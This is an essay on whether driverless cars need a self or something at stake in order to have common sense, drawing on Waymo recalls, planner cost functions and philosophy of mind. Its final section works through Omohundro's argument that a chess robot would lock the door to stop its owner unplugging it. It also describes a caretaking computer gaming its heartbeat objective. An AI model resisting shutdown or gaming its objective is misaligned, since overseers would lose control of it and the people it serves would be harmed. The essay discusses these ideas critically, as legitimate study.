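# Self-Preservation and Common Sense in Driverless Cars: Can a Machine with Nothing at Stake Judge Soundly?

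## How a driverless car decides, and why stakes came into question

A driverless car is a road vehicle whose software does all the driving, with nobody behind the wheel to take over. The best-known ones are the robotaxis of Waymo, a company that belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, put the fleet at 4,488 cars and cited Waymo's own claim of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Yet the same cars now and then do something in an unusual situation that hardly any human driver would do. Engineers tend to look for the cause in the software or its training. A more philosophical explanation is that the car has nothing to lose. No crash can hurt it, and so, the thought goes, it lacks the common sense of creatures with a life to protect. (Common sense here means everyday knowledge of how things and people behave,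 with the ability to apply it to situations nobody prepared for.)

The California Highway Patrol uses a manoeuvre called a rolling road block to clear debris or wrecks from a freeway. A patrol car switches on its lights and zigzags slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, which opens a gap in the traffic ahead where crews can work. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls that he had never heard of the practice when he first encountered it. He was confused, but he slowed down and stayed behind because the officer probably didn't want to be passed. In the autumn of 2026, a Waymo tried to overtake a rolling road block. According to Rivers, it drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked that way as well.

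Hogan knew no rule for this situation, but he had a fair idea of why police would weave across a road, and that was enough. We have to follow the steps from the sensors to the steering to see where a car's software can go wrong in the same situation.

### From sensors to steering

A driverless car carries cameras, radar and usually lidar, which times the return of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional map of the surroundings. Radar measures the speed of nearby objects. The software uses this data, and often a stored map, to compute where the car is and what solid things surround it. A road block is easy to detect at this stage because it is a large object ahead, moving slowly and partly sideways, with flashing lights.

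Next, a neural network, a program trained on a great many labelled examples, identifies each object by giving it a category and a probability, such as "car, 0.98" or "pedestrian, 0.91". In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a former senior safety adviser to the US road-safety regulator describes this as guessing from past examples. One of the essay's cases is a car from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, that ran into the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. Its model had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the length of an ordinary bus and rejected the lidar data, which were correct. At a road block, "police car" is probably an easy label to get right, but "police car holding back all traffic" is much harder, and the network will produce it only if its training included something similar.

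The software then predicts where each object will go over the next few seconds, typically as several possible paths with a probability for each. These predictions can be wrong in odd ways. The IEEE Spectrum essay describes a Cruise car that stopped halfway through a left turn in June 2022 because it had predicted that an oncoming Prius would turn, though the Prius was going too fast to do so. The Prius went straight and hit the Cruise car.

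Only now does the software choose. A planner draws up many candidate paths and scores each with a cost function, the formula by which a planner scores possible actions and picks the cheapest. A toy version might read

J = 10,000p + 50r + 5h + t

where p is the probability of a collision, r the number of traffic rules broken, h the number of harsh movements and t the seconds lost. The multipliers are weights, and they express how much the designers mind each thing. With made-up figures for the road block, the scores come out like this:

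| Candidate path | Collision | Rules | Harsh movement | Delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the patrol car | 5 | 0 | 0 | 120 | 125 |
| Pass on the shoulder | 20 | 50 | 5 | 0 | 75 |
| Stop in the lane | 200 | 50 | 5 | 150 | 405 |

The shoulder wins. If the designers add a term of 1,000 for disobeying the police, passing rises to 1,075 and the car stays behind. But the new term does nothing unless the recognition step has labelled the weaving as an order to hold back. (Real planners are far more elaborate, and designers forbid some actions outright instead of pricing them.)

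So the same bad manoeuvre can come from a wrong weight or a missing label. Waymo gives both as possible causes of an earlier freeway problem in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. It says cars could enter construction zones at speed by "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", by failing to recognise the zone, or both.

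### When the software cannot settle the matter

Sometimes no path scores well, or the software can't determine which reading of the scene is right. The car can then stop, preferably at the side of the road. The industry calls this a "minimal risk condition". The risk is minimal mainly for the car and its passengers, because a stopped car can block a junction for hours and keep fire engines out, according to the IEEE Spectrum essay.

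The alternative is remote assistance, in which staff elsewhere advise a driverless car that cannot resolve a situation. Waymo insists in *Advice, not control* (2026) that these people don't drive. The car's software sends a request, and an agent from a general pool looks at the scene and answers. The agent might suggest a path around an obstacle, which the software can use or reject. Waymo told a Senate inquiry that the whole exchange takes seconds and that the software resolves most of its requests before anyone answers. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

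Some requests are for reassurance. Waymo, quoted by Stanford CIS (the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School), says its cars are designed to treat a junction where the traffic lights have lost power as a four-way stop, but the software may still request a confirmation check. Other requests are for something closer to what Hogan had on the freeway. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) writes on behalf of a maker of driverless trucks that its staff help where a situation "would benefit from a human's judgment", such as an unusual road closure. If no one answers, the truck is meant to make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

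*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that seven companies all declined to say how often their remote staff step in. Until those figures are public, nobody outside the companies can tell how much human judgement goes into the driving, or how much of a good safety record is due to the software alone. The report also found that Tesla's staff, unlike most, can take over and drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

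Another weakness of remote assistance is that it helps only if the software detects that the situation is doubtful. Hogan at least knew he was confused at his first road block, but the planner in the toy example detects no doubt and sends no request, because passing on the shoulder scores best by a clear margin.

### Learned driving and reward

The design described so far is modular, with a separate program for each step. Newer systems merge some or all of the steps in one large neural network that takes in sensor data and puts out a path. Engineers train the network largely on recordings of human driving, adjusting it until its paths come close to the drivers' own. The preference for one path over another is then spread across millions of numbers inside the network, instead of being written down as explicit penalties, such as a penalty of 50 for breaking a rule. This makes it harder to explain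 why a car drove onto the shoulder.

Engineers can also use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, in which a system learns the actions that bring the most reward. Reward is just a number that the training program returns after each action. Suppose a simulated car meets a drifting plastic bag over and over, and that driving on earns 1 while braking hard earns −5. The software keeps an estimate of what each action is worth, starting from zero, and after every try it moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward received:

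new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate)

The car's estimated value for driving on is 0.1 after one try and about 0.88 after twenty. Twenty hard stops lower its estimated value for braking to about −4.4, so the car now drives through bags. If the designers had replaced the bag with a concrete block and set the reward for driving on at −1,000, the same arithmetic would have taught the car to brake.

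### What the car stands to lose

The −1,000 is a represented cost, meaning a penalty that designers write into a system's objective whether or not the event harms the system. When a real robotaxi hits a concrete block, passengers and other road users may be harmed, and Waymo may lose money. The software loses nothing that it could be said to care about, and copies of it keep driving more than four thousand other cars. It therefore has no stake, which in this debate means something a system itself stands to gain or lose by what it does.

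This leads to the claim that the car's judgement fails because it scores outcomes but loses nothing by them. Judgement here means deciding what matters in a particular situation and acting on it, including when to set a rule aside. On this view, adding a term for police orders addresses one failure but not its cause. A driver with a body to protect already cares about many things that no designer would think to list.

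In *The need of a "self" for self-driving cars*, Martin Schmalzried (2024) argues that current systems rely too heavily on prepared responses and outward-facing sensors, and that a car should instead monitor its own condition and interpret its surroundings by how they might affect it. The paper presents a theoretical design and reports no experiments.

Some failures do seem to fit the claim. In May 2026 Waymo reported, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), that on faster roads its cars "may slow but not stop" when they detect a flooded lane that might be impassable. The software detected the danger but responded too weakly. People who could drown also drive into floods, so the car's lack of a stake may not explain the failure. In terms of the toy formula, the weight on deep water may have been too low, and raising it might fix the problem without giving the car a stake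 in anything.

Other observers explain the same cars' failures without appealing to stakes. The IEEE Spectrum essay agrees that the systems lack judgement under uncertainty, but it attributes the failures to a world that doesn't match the training data. Hogan thinks the cars struggle because driving is a social activity, full of waves, nods and improvised order, and he expects companies to solve the hard cases one at a time, "recall by recall".

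Waymo has taken roughly that approach. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions, and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software in November 2026. If such updates work, the car presumably lacked information or a better rule. A defender of the claim can reply that a person needs no update to know that an officer who is out of sight is still there, and that needing a separate fix for each such failure shows a lack of common sense.

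The strength of the reply depends partly on how many odd situations there are. The industry calls them "edge cases", situations so unusual that nobody thought to prepare the car for them. If they really were few, a patient company could deal with them all. Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* quotes a federal regulator who objected to the term in July 2026, arguing that emergency scenes are neither rare nor extreme.

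### Three questions in one claim

The claim that a car judges badly because it has nothing to lose runs together several things that could come apart.

A driverless car already has a self in a minimal sense, because its software tracks the car's own width, speed and position and distinguishes them from everything else. Anyone who says the car lacks the self that common sense needs must mean something more than this, and must explain how it would help at a road block. Hogan got through his road block by understanding what the police were trying to do, and it isn't obvious that he had to think about himself at all.

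Whether a driverless car needs a stake to judge soundly is a separate question from whether it needs a conception of itself, because a system could have either without the other. A bacterium has something to lose, since it dies if it fails to find food, but it presumably has no conception of itself. A car could carry a detailed model of its own body and lose nothing when the body is wrecked. If a stake is necessary, it is still unclear whether being liable to damage is enough or whether the system must also feel something, as a frightened driver does.

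It might be enough for a driverless car to act as if it had common sense. As-if common sense means behaving as a person with common sense would, whatever produces the behavior. For a road worker clearing a wreck beyond the road block, it makes no difference why the approaching car hangs back. If as-if common sense is attainable, safety engineers can leave questions about selves and stakes to philosophers. But a system with nothing at stake may not be able to keep behaving this way in situations that its designers and training never covered. Anyone who claims that common sense requires a stake has to show that such a system can't.

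## Common sense and judgement, tested on driving

In *Machines like Us*, their 2022 book on common sense for AI, the computer scientists Brachman and Levesque imagine a self-driving car at a traffic light stuck on red. The car can avoid obstacles, follow a lane and calculate a route, but none of these abilities helps, so it waits indefinitely. A human driver would soon realise that the light was stuck and find a way round. Brachman and Levesque attribute the difference to common sense. That answer is only useful if we can say what common sense consists of, because having something at stake might be necessary for one part of it and irrelevant to the rest.

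### Knowledge, reasoning and judgement

The simplest definition treats common sense as a body of knowledge. In *AI's hardest problem?*, Marcus and Davis define it as the basic knowledge we expect ordinary people to have, for example that people don't like losing money and that you can keep a wallet in your pocket. On the road, it includes knowing that broken glass punctures tyres and that pigeons fly away.

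The oldest definition of common sense in AI comes from McCarthy (1959). In *Programs with Common Sense*, he proposed a program called the advice taker, which people would improve by telling it things. He wrote that a program has common sense if it "automatically deduces for itself a sufficiently wide ..." of what it hears and what it already knows. If someone told the advice taker that a parade was coming down the street, it would conclude that the street was closed and that it needed another route, whereas an ordinary program would need instructions for each step. Today's robotaxis are somewhere in between. Remote staff can advise a car about a single scene, but lasting improvements have usually come through software updates.

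Brachman and Levesque (2021), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, define common sense as the ability to put "ordinary, everyday, experiential knowledge" to good use in pursuing the practical aims of daily life. Someone who knows whether a grizzly bear weighs more than a wheelbarrow might do well in a trivia game and still lack this ability. The knowledge has to come to mind at the right time and affect what the person does, though it need not produce the right answer every time. TechTarget's *How common is commonsense AI?* quotes Brachman as saying that people are "reasonably right almost all the time".

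We can therefore separate commonsense knowledge, a stock of facts and rough generalisations, from commonsense reasoning, which uses that stock to explain or predict something. Kautz's (2023) review of the book *Machines Like Us* shows both at work at the stuck light. After five minutes on red, the most likely explanation is a broken signal, and the driver can make a U-turn and cross at the next junction. But if the driver hears a marching band and it's the Fourth of July, the street is probably closed for a parade. The driver should then look for a route that doesn't cross it, or go to a different shop. The driver needs judgement to decide whether this shop is worth a long detour, or whether it would be all right to creep through the red light.

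Driving skill is different from common sense and judgement. A skilled driver can hold a lane in a crosswind and still have no idea what to do at the light. Following the rule, which is to wait, makes things worse here.

Expertise, or deep knowledge of a narrow field, doesn't help much either, and machines acquired it long before they could do what small children do. Minsky's 1982 essay *Why People Think Computers Can't* compares two early programs. James Slagle's program solved college calculus problems with about 100 facts. Terry Winograd's program needed about 1,000 just to move toy blocks around, covering shapes, space, time and grammar. Its parts also had to check each other's results. If one part tentatively treated "pick" as a verb in "pick up the block", another could check that a block can be picked up. Minsky concluded that common sense is almost always more technically complicated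 than expertise.

He also said Slagle's program could make judgements, because some of its facts helped it tell which of two problems was probably easier. That program had nothing at stake, so anyone who thinks judgement requires a stake must mean a richer kind, such as recognising that a sensible rule would do harm in a particular case.

Most driving requires very little common sense. Brachman and Levesque think that people spend much of the day in mindless routine, including an uneventful drive to work, and turn to common sense when something unusual interrupts it. If common sense doesn't suggest a plausible next step, they analyse the problem more carefully. A car therefore needs a way to detect when its routine no longer fits the situation. The Waymo that tried to pass a rolling road block apparently lacked one.

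### What bears on this moment

A driver who knows everything necessary still has to pick it out from everything else he or she knows. AI researchers first met a technical version of this difficulty, which they called the frame problem, when they were describing actions in formal logic. In an example from Lormand (1998), *Frame Problem*, pressing a switch changes whether a lamp is lit, and selling the lamp changes who owns it. Logic alone doesn't imply that everything else stays the same, so the researchers also had to state that selling the lamp doesn't switch it off, that pressing the switch doesn't change the lamp's owner, and so on. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, they might need close to 100,000 statements, nearly all of them about properties that an action doesn't change.

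The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes this version as more or less solved. Roughly, a programmer can include a general assumption that things stay as they are unless something changes them.

Philosophers have used the same name for a much wider problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people seem able to decide based on what is relevant without explicitly considering everything that isn't, and the problem is to explain how. They can't be checking every fact for relevance, because a driver has no time to go through them all. A fixed list of relevant facts won't work either, because a fact's relevance can change. The date usually has nothing to do with traffic lights, but on the Fourth of July it may explain why one won't change.

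A car has to select what is relevant from what it detects and what its software contains. Lormand thinks the wider objections to AI have only a superficial connection with the original problem, and he may be right about the name, but the car still has to make that selection. Rakow (2023), in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, offers a way to do this that starts from the car's goals. A car approaching a crossing must slow down if people want to cross, whatever the colour of their shirts. The exact number of people doesn't matter either, unless the car also has the goal of saving time. A large group takes longer to cross, so a detour may be quicker. In Rakow's definition, a combination of observations, knowledge and beliefs is relevant if dropping any part of it would make the car do worse.

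This method is precise, but it depends on a model of the world in which the designers decide in advance what the car can have beliefs about. If they leave out parades, the method can't discover that a marching band is relevant. Rakow accepts that no such model will match reality and leaves the problem of unforeseen things to later work. Some philosophers would add that nothing is truly relevant to a system that doesn't care about anything, so goals assigned by designers aren't enough.

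### Rules and their exceptions

Once the car has picked out the right rule, it still has to determine whether the rule applies. In a standard illustration, a plan to cross a river by rowboat depends on the boat having oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, and anyone can go on adding conditions. AI researchers call this the qualification problem. "Go when the light is green" holds unless someone is still crossing, an ambulance is coming, the far side of the junction is full or a police officer is holding up a hand. The exceptions have exceptions too, because the officer may only be greeting a colleague.

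Nobody could write a separate rule for every case, because even twenty yes-or-no conditions can combine in 1,048,576 ways. Kautz raises a similar objection to the methods in *Machines Like Us*, which rely on rules about what is typical. The objection is that such rules need further rules to choose between competing explanations in every possible circumstance, and the number of rules becomes astronomical.

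Kautz prefers probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that a light stuck for five minutes is broken in 90% of cases and that a parade is responsible in the other 10%. Suppose also that drivers hear a marching band 80% of the time if there is a parade and 1% of the time if the light is broken. For a driver who hears a band, the probability of a parade is then

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.90

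The band raises the probability from 10% to about 90%, without anyone having to write a rule about bands and traffic lights. But the calculation works only if parades are already on the list of possible explanations, which brings back the relevance problem.

### Four hard cases

A car can drive over a plastic bag in its lane but should avoid a rock of the same size. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes similar choices in The Next Web's *Snowmen can’t walk — but your Tesla thinks they can* (2021), where drivers go straight over a torn paper bag but swerve around broken glass. Telling the bag from the rock mainly takes commonsense knowledge of materials, because lidar measures an object's shape and not its weight. A recognition network that labels both correctly has most of what it needs, and a penalty for hitting rocks supplies the rest. Stopping for everything would be a poor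 substitute for this knowledge. Mitchell wrote that self-driving cars were liable to brake suddenly for things no human would stop for, and that their most common accident was being hit from behind by a human driver.

Mitchell's best-known example is a snowman. The essay puts it in the road, while Mind Matters' *If You Think Common Sense Is Easy to Acquire…* puts it at the roadside and imagines a learner who fails a driving test by braking in case it crosses. A snowman is shaped roughly like a person, so a recognition network might label it a pedestrian, and the prediction software might then predict that it will cross the road. The car needs a very simple piece of commonsense reasoning to infer that something made of snow can't walk.

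A Tesla seems to have failed to make a similar inference. In an article for *Science*, Mitchell recalls an owner whose car kept stopping abruptly at one spot for no apparent reason. The owner then noticed a billboard of a sheriff holding up a stop sign, which the car's vision system had mistaken for a real one.

Mitchell says that a driver might plough through a pile of snow in the road but steer around a carefully built snowman. The driver may think the snowman has something solid inside, or may just not want to wreck something that children have made. In the second case, the driver is deciding what matters, which is judgement.

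When a ball rolls out from between parked cars, the main danger is a child whom no sensor has detected. The driver has to infer that somebody was playing with the ball and predict what that person will do next. According to Mitchell, babies show at around two to five months that they understand hidden objects still exist. Inferring the child from the ball takes more than that understanding, because the driver has never seen the child. An ice cream truck at the side of the road, another of Mind Matters' examples, requires the same kind of reasoning.

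The decision is easy once the software's calculation includes the possibility of a child. The toy cost function assigns 10,000 points to a collision, so driving on with a 1% chance of hitting a child scores 100. Braking early might score only 9, with 5 points for the harsh movement and 4 for the lost seconds, and the lower score is better. The hard part is getting the software to include that possibility, and it isn't obvious how having something to lose would help.

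In the last case, an officer waves traffic through a red light. Traffic law generally puts an officer's signals above the lights, so designers can add this exception as another rule instead of leaving it to the car's judgement. The car then mainly has to reason about people. It must work out whether the person is an officer, which lane the wave is for, and whether it means "go" or "stay there".

This becomes a real test of judgement if the officer waves the car on while a cyclist is still crossing, or if the person waving is a passer-by who has stopped to help after a crash. A rule that puts officers above traffic lights doesn't determine how far the car should trust the passer-by. In either case, the driver has to decide what matters most and act within a few seconds.

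### Whether rare cases run out

Engineers can prepare a car for all four of these now famous cases, but the dispute is about cases nobody has thought of.

Odd situations might be a serious problem even if each kind is very rare. Suppose there are a million kinds, and a car meets each one once in 10 billion miles on average. It will then meet an odd situation about once every 10,000 miles, which is often enough to matter. Yet after 100 million miles, a fleet will have met only about 1% of the kinds, so if each kind needs its own fix, the company will never finish.

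Mitchell concludes that more training data or more explicit rules probably won't solve the problem. Much of what people know about the world is unwritten, unspoken and not even conscious, so nobody can type it in. Babies start with some innate concepts and build on them by moving about, testing ideas and dealing with other people, and Mitchell thinks machines may have to learn in a similar way. Brachman and Levesque agree that collecting facts won't be enough, because the system must also know when to use them.

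Downes, in *How do you teach a car that a snowman won’t walk across the road?*, calls it a myth that drivers share a common core of knowledge and that a driverless car needs it. He says the people who rely on common sense to plough through leaves or pigeons are the ones who have accidents that "nobody could have predicted". He has a point about leaves, since a car that slows down for every pile doesn't need to know what is underneath. But a cautious car still has to work out whom to obey at a junction, and stopping is sometimes dangerous.

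Another reply is to make the roads more predictable. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, ridicules a suggestion that we should ask people to be "lawful and considerate" instead of building AI to cope with someone on a pogo stick in the middle of a highway. Such requests might deter some adults from behaving like this, but they won't do much about small children. They also won't help with the officer at the red light, who is already acting lawfully.

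A stronger reply is to question the arithmetic's assumption that a car has to learn each kind of situation separately. A driver who has never seen a runaway pram can use what they know about wheels, slopes and parents. If a learned model can do the same, a million kinds of situation may require only a few thousand pieces of knowledge, combined in new ways.

Vision-language models make this more plausible than it was when Mitchell wrote. These are neural networks, trained on huge collections of images and text, that can describe a scene and answer questions about it. Mitchell's essay was about networks that learned from examples labelled by people. A vision-language model can learn that children chase balls from stories and family photographs, even if no driving log contains such a scene. Current models can explain why a driver should slow down for a ball or why a snowman won't cross the road,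 so it has become hard to argue that such knowledge is too tacit for a machine to learn.

A model's ability to explain a hazard doesn't ensure that a car will respond to it. The car has to recognize the hazard without a prompt, while it is moving, and change its path accordingly. Someone who asks a model "What might follow this ball?" has already solved the relevance problem for it. The model must also be dependable. Kautz complained in 2023 that even the most sophisticated learned systems could fail unexpectedly and catastrophically on certain inputs. A model that is right about 99 balls in 100 could still drive dangerously.

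High scores on a collection of rare driving scenes would not by themselves show that a system has common sense. Mitchell points out that AI systems trained specifically for the tasks have matched a four-year-old on an IQ test and beaten people on a reading test without having the general abilities those tests were meant to measure. A model may likewise have been trained on discussions of the snowman, which go back years. A better test would use new scenes in closely matched pairs, such as a real officer and a picture of one, and require the system to drive. Handling many such pairs without a separate fix for each would be good evidence that the list of rare cases to fix doesn't have to be endless in practice.

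### What a stake would have to explain

Brachman and Levesque want researchers to study common sense as part of a complete system "with history, goals, desires, and drives". A driverless car already has goals, in the sense that its designers give it a destination and a set of penalties. Desires and drives suggest something more, which a defender of the stake claim can say the car lacks.

We can test that claim by asking of each ability whether a system with no stake would have to lack it, even with the same information and the same representation of how bad each outcome would be. Commonsense knowledge doesn't seem to need a stake, because a system can contain the fact that rocks are heavy without being afraid of them. Inferring from a ball in the road that a child may follow doesn't obviously need one either. Picking out what is relevant in an unforeseen situation, and judging what to do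 when the rules conflict or don't cover the case, are better candidates for abilities that do.

In both cases, a defender of the claim has to explain what a stake contributes that a well-chosen goal could not. The claim would be very hard to defend if a car with nothing to lose could deal sensibly with the passer-by, the cyclist and many other situations that were new to it.

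## What it can mean for a machine to have a self or a stake

Anyone who claims that sound judgement needs a self or a stake has to explain what they mean by those words. Both have several meanings, and a driverless car qualifies under some of them. "Self" can mean a system's grasp of which thing in the world it is, a model of its own abilities and errors, or a subject for whom things go well or badly.

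### Knowing which car this is

John Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979) opens with a story from a supermarket, where Perry, a philosopher, followed a trail of sugar along the floor, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with every trip round the counter, but Perry never caught up. Then he realised that he was the shopper. He had believed all along, correctly, that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

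According to Perry, no description can replace "I" here. "John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if we assume he believed that he was John Perry, and stating that belief requires "I" again. He calls beliefs about who one is, where one is and what time it is "locating beliefs". Two lost campers could mark the same sentences in a guidebook as true and still disagree about where they are.

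A robotaxi's stored map is like the guidebook. It may show every lane in the city, and a company server may plot the whole fleet on it, but the software can't steer by it until it determines which of the plotted cars it controls. It typically starts from a satellite position, which can be several metres off, and corrects this by matching sensor data to kerbs and poles on the map. The resulting position estimate functions as a locating belief. If the estimate shifts by the width of a lane, the car steers differently, even though nothing else on the map has changed.

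It is doubtful whether this requires a special inner "I". Millikan argues in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (2021) that the relations to the world an agent must take into account to act are generally not like the relation between "I" and the person it refers to. A driver, for example, needs the distance and direction of the kerb. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry says that critics misread him and that he never claimed we need such an inner word. When he sees a full mug of beer on the table, he learns something about himself, that he has a beer in front of him, and he can just pick it up.

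The same goes for a car. Its cameras sit on its own roof and its brake commands go to its own brakes, so "obstacle 20 metres ahead" is already about this car. An explicit link between the information and the car matters when the information comes from elsewhere, such as a message that car 2,107 is about to enter a closed lane. A car that braked for its own reflection in a mirrored shopfront would repeat Perry's mistake, and engineers could correct it without making the car care about anything.

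### A model of one's own abilities and errors

"I Am, Therefore I Think", a 2017 essay by the computer scientist Don Perlis in the American Philosophical Association's *Philosophy and Computers*, describes a robot that made a similar mistake. His team had programmed it to look for a woman called Julia whenever it heard her name, point at her and say "I see Julia". It often repeated this every few seconds. After several minutes, the team worked out that the robot was responding to its own voice. They fixed the problem with an efference copy, a stored copy of a command to act, which let the robot tell its own speech from other people's.

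An efference copy is a simple part of a self-model, which a system uses to monitor what it can do and whether its actions are having the intended effect. Cars have had something like this for decades in electronic stability control, which compares the angle of the steering wheel with how fast the car is turning and brakes individual wheels if the two don't match, as on ice. A robotaxi also monitors its own software to some extent, since it can request remote assistance. But this monitoring is patchy, and the toy planner at the road block had no measure of whether its labels fitted the scene.

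Perlis goes much further and concludes that all knowledge depends on self-knowledge. A stored fact in an AI program, such as "lane 2 closed", is only a string of symbols, and in most systems its connection to a real lane exists only in the designers' minds. Truth alone can't fix that connection, because many ways of matching words to things would make the same sentences true. Perlis suggests that the body fixes it. A person has an inner symbol for a hand and an inner representation of the hand, and nerves connect the representation to one particular hand. In his view, a system therefore needs to represent itself before its symbols can mean anything, and without meaning there is no knowledge or real thinking.

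The self he has in mind is "reflexive", meaning that it knows itself in the act of thinking or feeling. Having a pain, for example, is knowing about it, so people don't have the pain first and find out about it later.

Perlis calls the essay impressionistic, and its argument has a gap. Wiring already connects a car's symbol for its left front wheel to one particular wheel, much as nerves connect a person's representation of a hand to the hand. If a bodily connection is enough for meaning, the car's symbol has meaning. If meaning also requires reflexive self-knowledge, neither the hand example nor the robot example shows why. The robot could find Julia before the team gave it any way to recognise its own speech. Perlis says the repaired robot surely isn't self-knowing in any serious sense.

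He has a better example, borrowed from the AI researcher Patrick Winston. A sign on a table saw warns people not to wear gloves. The warning is puzzling, because gloves usually protect hands, until you picture a tooth of the saw catching the glove and dragging your hand into the blade. People may well reach this piece of common sense by imagining themselves at the saw, but picturing someone else's hand would work equally well. A self-model is indispensable when the answer depends on one's own body or equipment, as when a driver has to decide whether their van will fit under a bridge.

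Slagle's calculus program presumably had no self-model, yet it could estimate which of two problems was easier. If Perlis replies that it wasn't really thinking, then his claim is largely about how to use the word "thinking", and we can't infer from it what a car without a reflexive self would do wrong.

### A subject for whom things go well or badly

When people say that a driverless car has no self, they usually mean that nothing can be good or bad for it. A deep scratch on a dog is bad for the dog itself, while one on a car is bad for the owner, who has to pay for the repair.

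Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, approach this difference by asking whether a system evaluates its own behaviour and where its standard of success comes from. A planner can measure how far it is from a target at each moment, and reinforcement learning also evaluates what the behaviour led to over time. In both cases the standard comes from outside, as a cost function or a reward. They discuss several newer methods that reduce this dependence, such as rewarding a system for getting better at predicting its surroundings, but conclude that none yet produces an agent whose standards arise from its own organisation.

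This ideal comes from enactivism, a school of cognitive science that traces the mind to the way living things maintain themselves. On this view, sugar is good for a bacterium because the bacterium needs it to survive, regardless of what anyone wants the bacterium for.

*Conscious enactive computation* (2018) applies the idea to machines using Froese and Ziemke's distinction. A dishwasher on a timer controls its own behaviour, but people built it, whereas an organism produces and maintains itself. Villalobos has argued that even a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can count as self-determining because its organisation can form closed feedback loops. *Conscious enactive computation* rejects this, arguing that closed loops aren't enough to make something a self-maintaining whole.

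The talk abstract *Desire homuncularism*, which builds on the late work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, proposes instead that a genuine mind's goals are made up of simpler goals belonging to its parts. A corporation that replaces an employee still pursues profit, but a volunteer club changes its aims as members come and go, because the aims come from the members. On this view, minds are more like the club, while AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is more like the corporation and so doesn't really care about winning. The theory allows for a machine that does care, if it is built from the right kind of parts.

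A robotaxi can locate itself and, to some extent, monitor itself, so it is false to say it has no self if that means it lacks these abilities. If it means that nothing can go well or badly for the car, the claim is probably true today, but philosophers disagree about what would make it false.

### Five kinds of stake

The word "stake" covers at least five different things.

The weakest candidate is a represented cost, a penalty in the system's objective. Strictly speaking, this isn't a stake, because the system needn't lose anything. It belongs on the list because an engineer may reasonably think it can do everything a stake is supposed to do. We can detect one by reading the objective, or by changing a penalty and seeing whether the behaviour changes. The toy planner has one, since it stays behind the patrol car once the penalty for disobeying the police is 1,000 points. A car trained only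 to copy human drivers might avoid collisions without any explicit penalty for them.

The objective represented in a machine can differ from what its designers intended. In *Who cares about a computation?* (2026), Spivak imagines a computer that looks after a patient and counts a detected heartbeat as success. It could meet this objective by installing a device that plays the sound of a heartbeat, even while the patient dies.

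Instrumental self-preservation means staying intact or switched on because a goal requires it. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that we should expect it even from a chess robot, first in a 2008 talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), and more fully in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). Suppose the robot's only goal is to win as many games as possible. It can't win while unplugged. If it can foresee this and act on it, it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, even though nobody gave it a desire to survive.

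Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on, and there is a 50% chance that its owner will unplug it for good tonight. Locking the door would certainly keep the owner out, but it would take time in which the robot could have won 10 games. Leaving the door open is worth 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 games and locking it is worth 1,000 − 10 = 990, so the robot locks the door.

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro says that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble with this logic. But the result depends on the robot's other goals. If leaving the door open for its owner is worth as much as 600 games, that option scores 1,100 and wins. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the general point that self-preservation can serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals taken together.

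Others dispute how far the argument extends. The wider thesis is that many different goals would lead an AI system to seek power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines the leading defences of this thesis and finds them too weak to support the fears based on it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) partly defends the thesis but concedes that in many situations it doesn't help us predict what an agent will do.

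To test for instrumental self-preservation, we can break the link between the system's survival and its goal. If the chess robot learns that an identical robot will play all its remaining games, most of its reason to lock the door should disappear. Omohundro thinks some reason would remain, because a system can be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of a copy's. Similarly, even a robotaxi that planned far ahead might have little reason to save itself, since another car could usually finish the trip.

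Homeostasis means keeping internal quantities, such as temperature or energy, within the range a system needs. James Watt's governor does something like this for a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, it spins a pair of weighted arms faster, which makes them rise and partly close the steam valve, slowing the engine. Perlis uses the governor as an example of self-control that involves no self-knowledge. To test for homeostasis, we can push the quantity out of range and see whether the system restores it, but we also have to check that the system needs it in that range. A thermostat will bring a room back to 20 degrees, but it doesn't need the room at that temperature, since it would work just as well at 12.

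A system is precarious if it ceases to exist unless its own activity keeps it going. A bacterium is precarious because its chemistry continually rebuilds the membrane and everything else that makes the chemistry possible, so it will fall apart if the chemistry stops for good. A car is not precarious in this sense, since it will still exist next month if its software is switched off today.

*The theoretical foundations of enaction* (Beer and Di Paolo, 2023) distinguishes systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility within precariousness. Roughly, these concern the whole system, the processes that make it up and the energy that sustains it. A car is fragile as a whole, since a lorry can crush it, but its tyres would still be tyres if it stopped driving.

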